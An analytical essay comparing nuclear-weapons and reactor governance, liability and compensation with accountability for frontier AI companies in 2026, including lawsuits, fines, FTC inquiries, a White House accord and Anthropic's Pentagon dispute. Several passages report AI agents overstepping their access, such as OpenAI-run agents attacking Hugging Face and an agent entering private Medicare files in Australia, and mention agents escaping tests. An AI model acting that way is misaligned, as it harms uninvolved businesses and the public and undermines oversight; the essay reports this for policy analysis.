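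The checks on a president are weaker than the president's mandate, because most take too long. Impeachment needs votes in both houses of Congress, and invoking the 25th Amendment needs the agreement of the vice president and a majority of the cabinet. A president could order a launch before either process began. Officers might refuse an illegal order, but they would have only minutes to judge it, and the military does not encourage doubts. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him. Gibbons acknowledges questions about how well these checks would work, and notes that some members of Congress want to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first.

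AI executives also face more resistance than their legal powers suggest. Their employees can refuse to work, leave for a competitor, or talk to reporters. Courts can order a company to stop an unlawful activity, though usually only if a plaintiff can show harm. Competitors can also apply pressure. After the Hugging Face attack, executives at other AI companies publicly called on OpenAI to disclose more (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).

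None of these checks has to operate before a release, and some can make a company less careful. Employees with stock may want a product to succeed. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used their power to bring back the chief executive the board had dismissed. Competitors may demand openness after an accident and still hurry to release their own models.

Competition also increases the number of people who can make a dangerous mistake. Suppose that five companies can each build the same dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. If their judgments are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 41%:

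1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Real companies see similar evidence and watch each other, so their judgments are not independent and the true figure would probably be lower. But one careful company cannot remove the risk, while the president can decide that the United States will not launch.

The strongest point in Gibbons's favor is that an AI company can have time for outside review. A president may need to decide before incoming missiles arrive, which is the usual excuse for letting one person decide alone. OpenAI announced that Astra was at the Critical level almost four weeks after saying it might be, and an outside body could have reviewed the evidence in that time. The speed of the technology does not require giving an AI executive the final word, though doing so may be convenient for business.

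### Who sets the acceptable level of risk

Different people have set the limits for different nuclear and AI risks, and only some of those limits include a number.

| Risk | Who set the limit | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere, 1945 | Scientists on the project | Disputed; Buck reported three in a million |
| Accidental explosion of a nuclear weapon, from 1968 | Defense Department | One in a million in an accident |
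| Death from a civilian reactor accident, from 1986 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | For people nearby, 0.1% of their risk of death from other accidents |
| Presidential launch order | The president, case by case | No number |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" severe harm |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission comes closest to a democratic process. Congress created it, the president appoints its members with the Senate's consent, and it consulted the public before adopting its safety goals. The Defense Department's engineers reported to officials whom voters could replace, but most voters knew nothing about the limits.

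In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a risk and leave others to decide whether it is acceptable. He considered it a sign of an autocratic society when experts made that decision themselves. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have overstepped in this way by setting risk limits for everyone.

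The Manhattan Project violated Starr's standard first, since its scientists estimated the chance of igniting the atmosphere and apparently accepted the result without asking an elected official. Khlaaf and West's argument is stronger for civilian reactors, where regulators eventually set a public limit.

Starr also distinguished between the risk to an individual and the risk that many people die in one event. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year for every million people. Compton's supposed limit of three in a million is well below that when measured as a risk to one person. But igniting the atmosphere would have killed everyone at once, so a limit on individual risk is a poor guide to catastrophic risk.

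OpenAI's framework defines how bad a harm must be to count as severe, but not what probability of such harm is acceptable. One defense of this omission is that nobody can calculate the odds that a new model will cause a disaster, because there is too little experience with such models and too many ways to misuse them, and that a made-up number could give false confidence. In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a race to AGI ends with humans losing control. His own estimate was above 90%. It depends heavily on contestable assumptions, so it is weak evidence of the true risk, but publishing an estimate at least lets others challenge it.

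A company that gives no number can still say what evidence would make it stop, and outsiders can then check whether it stopped. The words "sufficiently minimize" don't give them enough to check, because OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient and can revise its framework when it no longer agrees with it.

Government testing of models before release has so far left the decision to the companies. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order under which federal officials can examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reports that participation is voluntary. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, said the arrangement could work but questioned how long it would last if firms building the equivalent of cyber weapons could decline to cooperate.

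Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed making AI model evaluations mandatory under a Department of Energy program, according to King & Spalding's *White House issues executive order on AI innovation and security*. Mandatory evaluations would give officials evidence that companies can now withhold. Congress would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable and whether a company may release a model that fails.

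## Who answers for the harm

People harmed by an AI model can sue the company that made it, while those harmed by American nuclear tests had to sue the US government, which could claim immunity. In a democracy, state control is supposed to make up for this because officials answer to the legislature and to voters. But Congress supervised the nuclear program through a committee that wanted it to grow, and the government took decades to pay the people it had exposed to fallout.

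### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and from 1954 the Defense Department had a similar duty on atomic matters.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could write legislation, while most joint committees of Congress can only study a subject and report on it. Both chambers sent it their atomic energy bills, and its members guided those bills through the House and Senate and settled differences between the two versions. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission also needed the committee's authorization for construction projects, and from 1963 it needed authorization for the rest of its budget. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, in *Government of the Atom* (1963),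 judged the committee probably the most powerful in the history of Congress.

The committee mostly used its power to push for a larger nuclear program. Its chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and two years later he called for a huge increase in the production of atomic weapons. The committee also protected Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge of nuclear submarines, from superiors who wanted to retire him. Because it heard most evidence about weapons in secret, other members of Congress could rarely check what it told them.

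The committee did sometimes force the Commission to be more open. In 1956 the Commission allowed a company to start building a reactor near Detroit, although its own safety advisers had said there was not enough evidence that the design was safe. Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman at the time, was furious that the advisers' report was secret. In 1957 Congress required the Commission to publish such reports and hold public hearings. The committee also held long public hearings on fallout that year, where scientists could disagree openly with the Commission.

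Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977. In 1980 an ordinary House investigations subcommittee published *The Forgotten Guinea Pigs*, which concluded that the Commission had disregarded and suppressed evidence that fallout was harming people and animals. The timing suggests that the Joint Committee was too close to the program to investigate this itself, though the subcommittee also had newly released documents.

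### Fallout in Nevada and Utah

The United States exploded about 100 nuclear devices above ground in Nevada between January 1951 and July 1962. The Atomic Energy Commission preferred to test when the wind was blowing away from Las Vegas and Los Angeles, so much of the fallout landed on ranches and small towns in Nevada, Utah and Arizona. A test on May 19, 1953 dropped so much fallout on St. George, Utah, that officials told residents to stay indoors. In 1955 a Commission booklet told people near the test site that the best thing they could do was not worry about fallout.

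Ranchers who had lost thousands of sheep in 1953 sued first. Judge Sherman Christensen ruled against them in 1956, after government experts testified that fallout had not killed the animals. In 1982 he ordered a new trial because he found that the government had deceived his court by withholding evidence, but an appeals court reversed him. The ranchers' case was hard to prove because the government they were suing controlled both the nuclear tests and most of the information about them.

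In *Allen v. United States*, nearly 1,200 people later brought claims over cancers, and the court tried 24 of the claims as test cases. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but not over a "discretionary function", meaning a choice that calls for a policy judgment. In May 1984 Judge Bruce Jenkins ruled that the decision to test in Nevada was such a choice, but that the people running the tests had been negligent in carrying it out. They had not properly warned residents, measured their exposure or taught them simple precautions, such as washing off the dust.

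Jenkins also had to decide whether fallout had caused each cancer, which is hard because a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other. He looked at how much radiation each person had probably received and how strongly radiation was linked to their type of cancer. He found for the plaintiffs in 10 of the 24 cases, mostly leukemias, and awarded them about $2.66 million.

The Tenth Circuit reversed this ruling in April 1987. It held that officials had also been making policy when they decided how much to warn and measure, because they were weighing public safety against the needs of the test program and the risk of panic. The government was therefore immune even if the officials had been careless. Judge Monroe McKay agreed with the result, but observed that Americans might be surprised to find the rule that "the king can do no wrong" still in force 200 years after they got rid of George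 III. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 1988.

The plaintiffs could not turn to the contractors either. In October 1984, five months after Jenkins's ruling, Congress passed an amendment by Senator John Warner that converted lawsuits against test contractors into lawsuits against the government, including cases already in court. The contractors included the University of California and the companies that operated the test site. After the *Allen* plaintiffs lost their appeal, the government was the only possible defendant, and it was immune. DuPont's indemnity at Hanford also protected a contractor, but it still left a party responsible for paying claims.

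Soldiers who had watched the tests from trenches did no better, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1950 that members of the armed forces could not sue over injuries connected with their service.

### Compensation without a trial

Congress finally offered payments in the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which President George H. W. Bush signed on October 15, 1990. The law includes an apology on behalf of the nation. People who had lived downwind had to show that they had been in a listed county for long enough during the tests and later developed a listed disease. They did not have to prove that fallout caused their illness.

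By the time the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act expired in June 2024, the government had approved more than 40,000 claims worth about $2.6 billion. Congress renewed the act on July 4, 2025, as part of a large tax and spending law, and raised some of the payments.

| Claimant | Before the lapse | Since July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People who lived downwind of the tests | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| People who took part in the tests | $75,000 | $100,000 |
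| Uranium workers | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| People in listed areas exposed to Manhattan Project waste | Nothing | $50,000 or their medical costs, if higher; $25,000 to families of the dead |

The 2025 law, passed 80 years after the first atomic test, also covers people in New Mexico who lived downwind of it. Many of those exposed as adults had died by the time it passed. Claimants have until the end of 2027 to apply. Congress left out some places whose residents had asked to be included, such as Guam.

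The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested its largest bombs, have received much less than a tribunal decided they were owed. Under an agreement that took effect in 1986, the United States provided a $150 million fund, and the islanders, who could not vote in American elections, gave up their claims in American courts. A tribunal set up under the agreement later awarded more than $2 billion, but the fund ran out of money to pay it.

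State control therefore brought accountability slowly, and mainly for people with advocates in Congress. No senior official lost a job or went to prison over the Nevada fallout. But the government could still pay people in 2025 for something it did in 1945, while a private company might have gone bankrupt or dissolved by then. The compensation scheme reached far more people than the 10 who won in Jenkins's court, because claimants did not have to prove what caused their cancer.

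### Insuring private nuclear power

Private companies that wanted to build reactors in the 1950s could be sued, but they could not buy enough insurance. A March 1957 study for the Commission estimated that the worst plausible accident at a large reactor would kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers together could offer only $60 million of cover. The reactor builders General Electric and Westinghouse warned that they would not go ahead on those terms.

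Congress responded in September 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Reactor owners had to buy all the private insurance available, which was $60 million, and the government promised to pay up to $500 million more. Nobody had to pay for damage beyond this $560 million, which was 8% of the property damage in the study's worst case.

In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's promise to pay for nuclear accidents with money from the industry. If an accident costs more than the damaged plant's insurance covers, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute to a shared pool.

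| Source of money | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the plant | Insurers, for premiums the owner pays every year | $500 million since January 2024 |
| Industry pool | The owners of every large reactor, but only after an accident | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or nearly $16 billion in total |
| Anything more | Congress, which must consider how to compensate the remaining victims | No fixed sum |

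Owners have to pay at most about $25 million per reactor per year, so the pool could take several years to fill. After a serious accident, owners must also give up most of their legal defenses, so victims would not have to prove negligence. In 2024 Congress extended the law to the end of 2065. A separate part of the law still requires the government to indemnify the contractors that run its nuclear weapons plants.

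The insurers paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, and nobody has ever drawn on the industry pool. The pool could fall far short after a disaster like the one at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011. The plant's owner has paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, several times the American limit. Japanese law sets no limit on what a reactor's owner owes, but the company could pay only because the government lent it the money.

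Critics call the limit a subsidy, because without it owners would have to insure against much larger losses or risk bankruptcy. Supporters answer that the government has never paid a claim for an accident at a commercial reactor and that victims get their money faster than they would from ordinary lawsuits. Economists disagree widely about how much the limit is worth. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it was worth about $22 million a year for each reactor under the rules of the time. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and got $2.3 million, and in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000.

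These estimates differ so much because they depend on how often very large accidents happen, and there have been too few of them to know. The limit is a subsidy in the economic sense, since part of the risk falls on people who did not agree to bear it. The lower estimates suggest that the subsidy has little effect on the price of electricity.

### Lawsuits against AI companies

AI companies have no liability cap like the one in the Price-Anderson Act. Someone who sues an AI company for negligence must show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under product liability law, a company can also be liable for selling a defective product, in some cases even if it was careful.

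Three lawsuits filed in San Francisco in October 2026 bring negligence, product liability and other claims against OpenAI (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026). One concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, and the other two concern users who say the chatbot made them psychotic. Eight states have also sued the company in their own courts, alleging that it did too little to protect vulnerable users such as children and the elderly (PYMNTS, *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues*).

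OpenAI has two main defenses. The first is that somebody else caused the harm. In a case over the suicide of Adam Raine, aged 16, the company blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The second is that product liability law does not apply. In a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a federal court in Florida in October that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). OpenAI also argued that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information the chatbot provides.

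Another federal judge in Florida rejected a similar defense in May 2025 and let a mother's product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI go forward. The companies involved settled in January 2026, so no higher court decided the point. Settlements compensate families, but the next plaintiff has to argue the same question again.

OpenAI would find it harder to blame a user for the attack on Hugging Face, because its own staff were running the agents. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has suggested that developers should be liable for any harm from hacks that result from their cybersecurity tests. The main federal law against hacking is less useful here, because most of its offenses require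 intent to break in. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants in civil cases from arguing that they are not responsible because an AI acted autonomously.

Negligence law works reasonably well when one person is badly hurt and the chat logs survive. It would work less well if a model helped someone start an epidemic or gave slightly bad advice to millions of people. Each victim would then struggle, as the *Allen* plaintiffs did, to prove what caused the injury.

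### Statutes and fines

New laws on frontier AI mostly punish companies for hiding information or failing to assess risks, and they apply whether or not anyone has been hurt.

| Law | What it requires | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
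| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar rules; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's law on AI therapy, in force since August 2025 | Do not offer AI as a therapist | $10,000 per violation |
| European Union's AI Act, with fines for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

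OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026. At that level, the highest European fine for breaking these rules would be about $1 billion, and the highest California fine for a single violation would equal about 15 minutes of revenue. Publicity may worry a company more than a California fine of that size, and a prosecutor could also charge several violations at once.

Victims cannot sue under the California law for a company's failure to follow its framework, since only the state's attorney general can enforce those rules. They may still be able to use the company's published promises as evidence in an ordinary negligence case. A revised EU directive will soon give European victims a clearer way to sue. Under the directive, software, including AI, counts as a product, and courts can in some cases presume a defect when a company refuses to disclose evidence. It covers products put on the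 market after December 9, 2026.

A bill introduced in Illinois in 2026, with OpenAI's support, proposed to protect AI developers from liability for mass deaths or very large financial losses if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Unlike the Price-Anderson Act, the bill did not set up a fund to pay victims.

All of these rules depend on regulators finding out what happened, which makes company employees an important source of information. California's law protects employees who assess critical safety risks if they report a serious danger, and it requires the largest companies to set up an anonymous reporting channel. In 1978, two decades after the first commercial nuclear power plants opened, Congress gave workers at these plants a federal right to complain about safety without losing their jobs. Senator Charles Grassley proposed similar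 federal protection for AI workers in May 2025.

A House of Commons committee listed ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, including poor protection for whistleblowers, unclear liability and the lack of any duty to report incidents or near misses, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Former employees had told the committee that contracts and money discouraged staff from speaking up.

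### The American inquiries

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The inquiry had begun that summer, CBS News reported in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks after that confirmation, the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The News International reported that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and that the agency also intended to question senior executives under oath.

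Companies must answer the FTC's demands, so the inquiry is a stronger source of information than voluntary testing. The agency can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and its investigations can end in civil penalties, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). But consumer protection law is well suited to a company that exaggerates how safe its chatbot is, and less suited to an agent that escapes from a test and attacks a business that was never the company's customer.

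The Justice Department also set up a task force for AI cases in a memorandum of October 13, National Law Review reports. The task force is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement, write guidance for prosecutors, and advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". Prosecutors are expected to notify it, when it asks, before they bring charges in AI matters. National Law Review's lawyers expect this to slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another office to appeal to.

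### OpenAI in Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent told to collect Australian public health data got into private files on a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The files held general data. OpenAI noticed in August and told the government in September by writing to a public email inbox, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

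Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered questions from a parliamentary committee in Sydney on October 6. He said that OpenAI's response "was not good enough" and that the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations around the world about incidents with misbehaving agents (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

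The Australian government was also slow to respond to OpenAI's warning, according to emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australian police said they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the hack minor. HeadTopics reports that it broke no existing law, so OpenAI is unlikely to face any penalty.

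On November 10 Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid official review. One was to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time, and another was to consider a new offense for companies that fail to prevent their models from breaking the law. Prosecutors would not have to prove intent, only that the company had not taken proper precautions. The government published the recommendations but not the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so Australians don't know what it concluded about its own mistakes.

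The government also proposed a regulator that could enforce safety standards and require independent evaluations. The parliamentary committee's final report was more detailed, and its 46 recommendations included embedded evaluators with employee-like access. The committee also wanted some protection for companies that report incidents, so that regulators could not penalize them using the reports themselves. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that regulators could still investigate independently, and that none of this has changed the law yet.

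Protecting companies that report failures is a reasonable trade, because Australia learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI. But a company could report every serious failure promptly and use the protection to avoid paying for any of them. The committee's version reduces this risk by protecting the report but not the conduct it describes.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has preferred to let the companies supervise themselves. On September 29, 2026 the president and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the two-page text, under which each company that trains or deploys frontier models should:

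- monitor its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, and make sure they do not break into other systems;
- have an internal team check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems;
- hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them too;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally" binding, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called its commitments voluntary. A court could not order a company to keep them, although the FTC might treat a broken public promise as deceptive.

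Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Ferguson of the FTC and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff (*Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, Fortune, 2026). It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

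Trump asked the group both to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect the public. The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and Congress split it up partly because these duties conflicted. Ferguson now investigates the AI companies while sitting on a body that is supposed to help their industry lead the world. There is no sign so far that this has weakened his investigation, but the Joint Committee's record is a reason to watch for it.

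On December 3 the task force met the companies and agreed on dates, which CNA (2026) lists from a White House statement.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce how they will introduce controls, including ones to stop models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways |
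| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired its auditor. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the White House statement, as reported, includes no penalty for missing a deadline and no requirement to publish an audit. Public companies also hire their own financial auditors, but the law sets what those auditors must examine and lets regulators punish them for careless work.

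### A company that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could award, and so the threat of a lawsuit does not fully deter it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the problem in 1986. Suppose that a company worth $1 trillion wants to train a model that has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm to other people. The expected harm is $10 billion:

0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

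But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion:

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

The remaining $9 billion falls on everyone else. If a $4 billion safeguard would eliminate the danger, society should want the company to buy it, because it would prevent $10 billion in expected harm. But a company that cared only about its shareholders would refuse, because the safeguard would save them at most $1 billion.

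The figures are invented but close to the size of the real companies. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its IPO price. Most of that value rests on investors' hopes for future profits and would probably collapse after a disaster, so victims would recover much less. Shareholders would lose their investment but owe nothing more. A company's leaders may also care about harm for reasons other than money, and would then buy the safeguard anyway.

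The US government could easily have paid the claims over nuclear testing in Nevada by taxing or borrowing, but the courts held that it was immune. An AI company has no such immunity, but it may not have enough money to pay for the harm it causes.

Compulsory insurance could help with losses somewhat larger than a company can afford. An insurer would charge a careless company more and might inspect it, as nuclear insurers inspect reactors. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new kinds of AI risk, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than the $500 million in cover that the owner of a single nuclear plant must carry.

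Cristian Trout argued in 2024 for copying several parts of the Price-Anderson Act. Developers would have to insure themselves against AI catastrophes and would be liable even if nobody proved negligence, but only up to a limit. The government would insure the largest losses and charge each company a fee based on how risky experts judged it to be. The fee would matter most, because the company would pay it before any disaster and could reduce it by becoming safer.

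A shared industry pool would also give companies a reason to watch each other, since all would pay for any one company's accident. Nuclear operators set up their own inspection body in 1979, after Three Mile Island showed how much one operator's accident could hurt the rest. But the nuclear pool spreads its nearly $16 billion over about 95 reactors. To match it, six AI companies would each have to promise about $2.7 billion, an amount the largest could afford.

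A limit on liability without a good fee would make the judgment-proof problem worse. In the example, a limit of $16 billion would reduce the company's expected loss from $1 billion to $16 million, giving the company even less reason to buy the safeguard. The risk from reactors was also easier to price than the risk from AI models, because a regulator licensed every reactor and engineers could study how they failed. Nobody has comparable records for models that are a few months old.

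The law professor Gabriel Weil suggested another approach in 2024, which would make companies pay extra for small accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose that the same carelessness in the example has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident. A court could cover the missing $9 billion by adding $90 billion in punitive damages whenever the minor accident happens:

$9 billion ÷ 0.1 = $90 billion

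Weil's proposal to award punitive damages after a minor accident would make the company account for the risk of a disaster while it can still pay. It would also require a court to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and to award a sum far out of proportion to the actual injury. The Supreme Court has said that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, so the proposal would probably face a serious legal challenge. Some disasters might also happen without a minor accident first.

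### Harm that leaves nobody to sue

None of these methods can deal with human extinction. Damages are meant to compensate victims and deter people from causing harm. After extinction there would be no victims to compensate, no court to award damages and no company to pay them. Since everyone would know this beforehand, the prospect of a lawsuit could not deter anyone either. A larger insurance fund or a longer prison sentence would not help.

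The people who take the risk would die too, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. But they may accept odds that most people would refuse if they think a dangerous model will probably make them rich or cure diseases, or that a rival will build it if they don't. Personal fear did not stop the physicists who tested the first bomb after calculating that it would not ignite the atmosphere.

For this kind of risk, accountability has to come before the harm. A company might have to get permission before a dangerous training run, prove its safety claims to an outside body, and stop if it could not prove them. Courts would punish it for breaking these rules, without waiting for a disaster that could bankrupt the company or destroy the courts themselves. Nuclear operators already work this way, since they can lose their licenses over a faulty safety system that has never hurt anyone.

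In 2026, the House of Commons committee proposed similar powers for a British regulator, which could require independent checks, pause high-risk training and tests, and block a release. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk the public should accept, and the country's AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence (Society for Computers & Law).

Such a regulator would sometimes stop a safe and useful model, and the people who missed out on a better medicine as a result might never know. It could also grow too close to the industry or hide its errors, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. Publishing its decisions and letting outside experts challenge them would make this less likely, and so would giving the job of promoting AI to another agency.

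## How far a government can take control of private AI companies

Courts and regulators act on an AI company from outside. The US government could also use its position as a customer, order a company to supply it, buy part of the company, or take it over completely. The table lists these options from weakest to strongest.

| Lever | Legal basis | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | Money from Congress, spent under procurement law | Integrated circuits for missiles and spacecraft, 1960s |
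| Contract terms | The government's freedom to decide what it will buy | Patent clauses in Manhattan Project contracts |
| Exclusion from government work | Supply chain laws of 2010 and 2018 | Kaspersky antivirus software, 2017 |
| Compulsory orders | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Ventilators from General Motors, 2020 |
| Licensing | For AI models, a new act of Congress | Civilian reactors, since 1954 |
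| Part ownership | An agreement with the company, and money from Congress | Intel, 2025 |
| Joint project | Money from Congress, and contracts | The Sematech chip consortium, 1987 |
| Nationalization | In most cases a new act of Congress, with fair payment to the owners | Railroads, 1917 to 1920 |

### Buying and contract terms

A buyer has the most influence when a company has few other customers. In 1962 the US government bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American firms produced. By 1968 its share had fallen to about 37%, because commercial computer makers were buying them too. Frontier AI had a large commercial market almost from the start. The Pentagon's main agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, and by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was earning that much about every 26 hours.

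The government can also attach conditions to its money. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense (the administration calls it the Department of War), told his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. A company that dislikes a condition can normally give up the contract and sell to someone else, but when Anthropic refused Hegseth's clause, the government did much more than end the contract.

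### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the history of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. American intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work, and signed a $200 million agreement with the company in July 2025. Anthropic placed fewer restrictions on the Pentagon than on its commercial customers, and allowed it to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack a target without a person deciding.

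In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought existing law did not account for how much surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

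Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and its main negotiator, objected to a company limiting the military beyond what the law requires. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that officials who needed an exception would have to call the company in real time. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about Claude's part in a military operation. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, reports that the operation was the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, but officials still wondered whether someone at the company might object to the next one.

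On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

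Amodei refused in public. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth's formal decisions, dated March 3, were narrower and relied on two laws. Michael was still negotiating on March 4, when he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the 2018 law sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. The courts reached opposite results.

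| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was Anthropic a risk under that law? | No | Yes |
| Did the government punish Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract term |
| Did the government need to hear Anthropic first? | Yes | No, a hearing afterward was enough |
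| Result | Permanent injunction against the government | The exclusion stands, by two votes to one |

Lin found that a four-page memorandum by Michael contained the government's entire rationale. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might have a "backdoor" into Claude and could disable it during a war. The government retreated from this claim after Anthropic showed that the company could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but ruled that it had illegally made an example of a critic.

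Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law covers the risk that someone might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so that it fails to do its job. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains Claude to refuse a task. He did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law covers what a supplier does to a product, whatever the motive. The majority also let Hegseth make what it called a "clean break" without first checking each military system to see whether Claude was safe to keep there.

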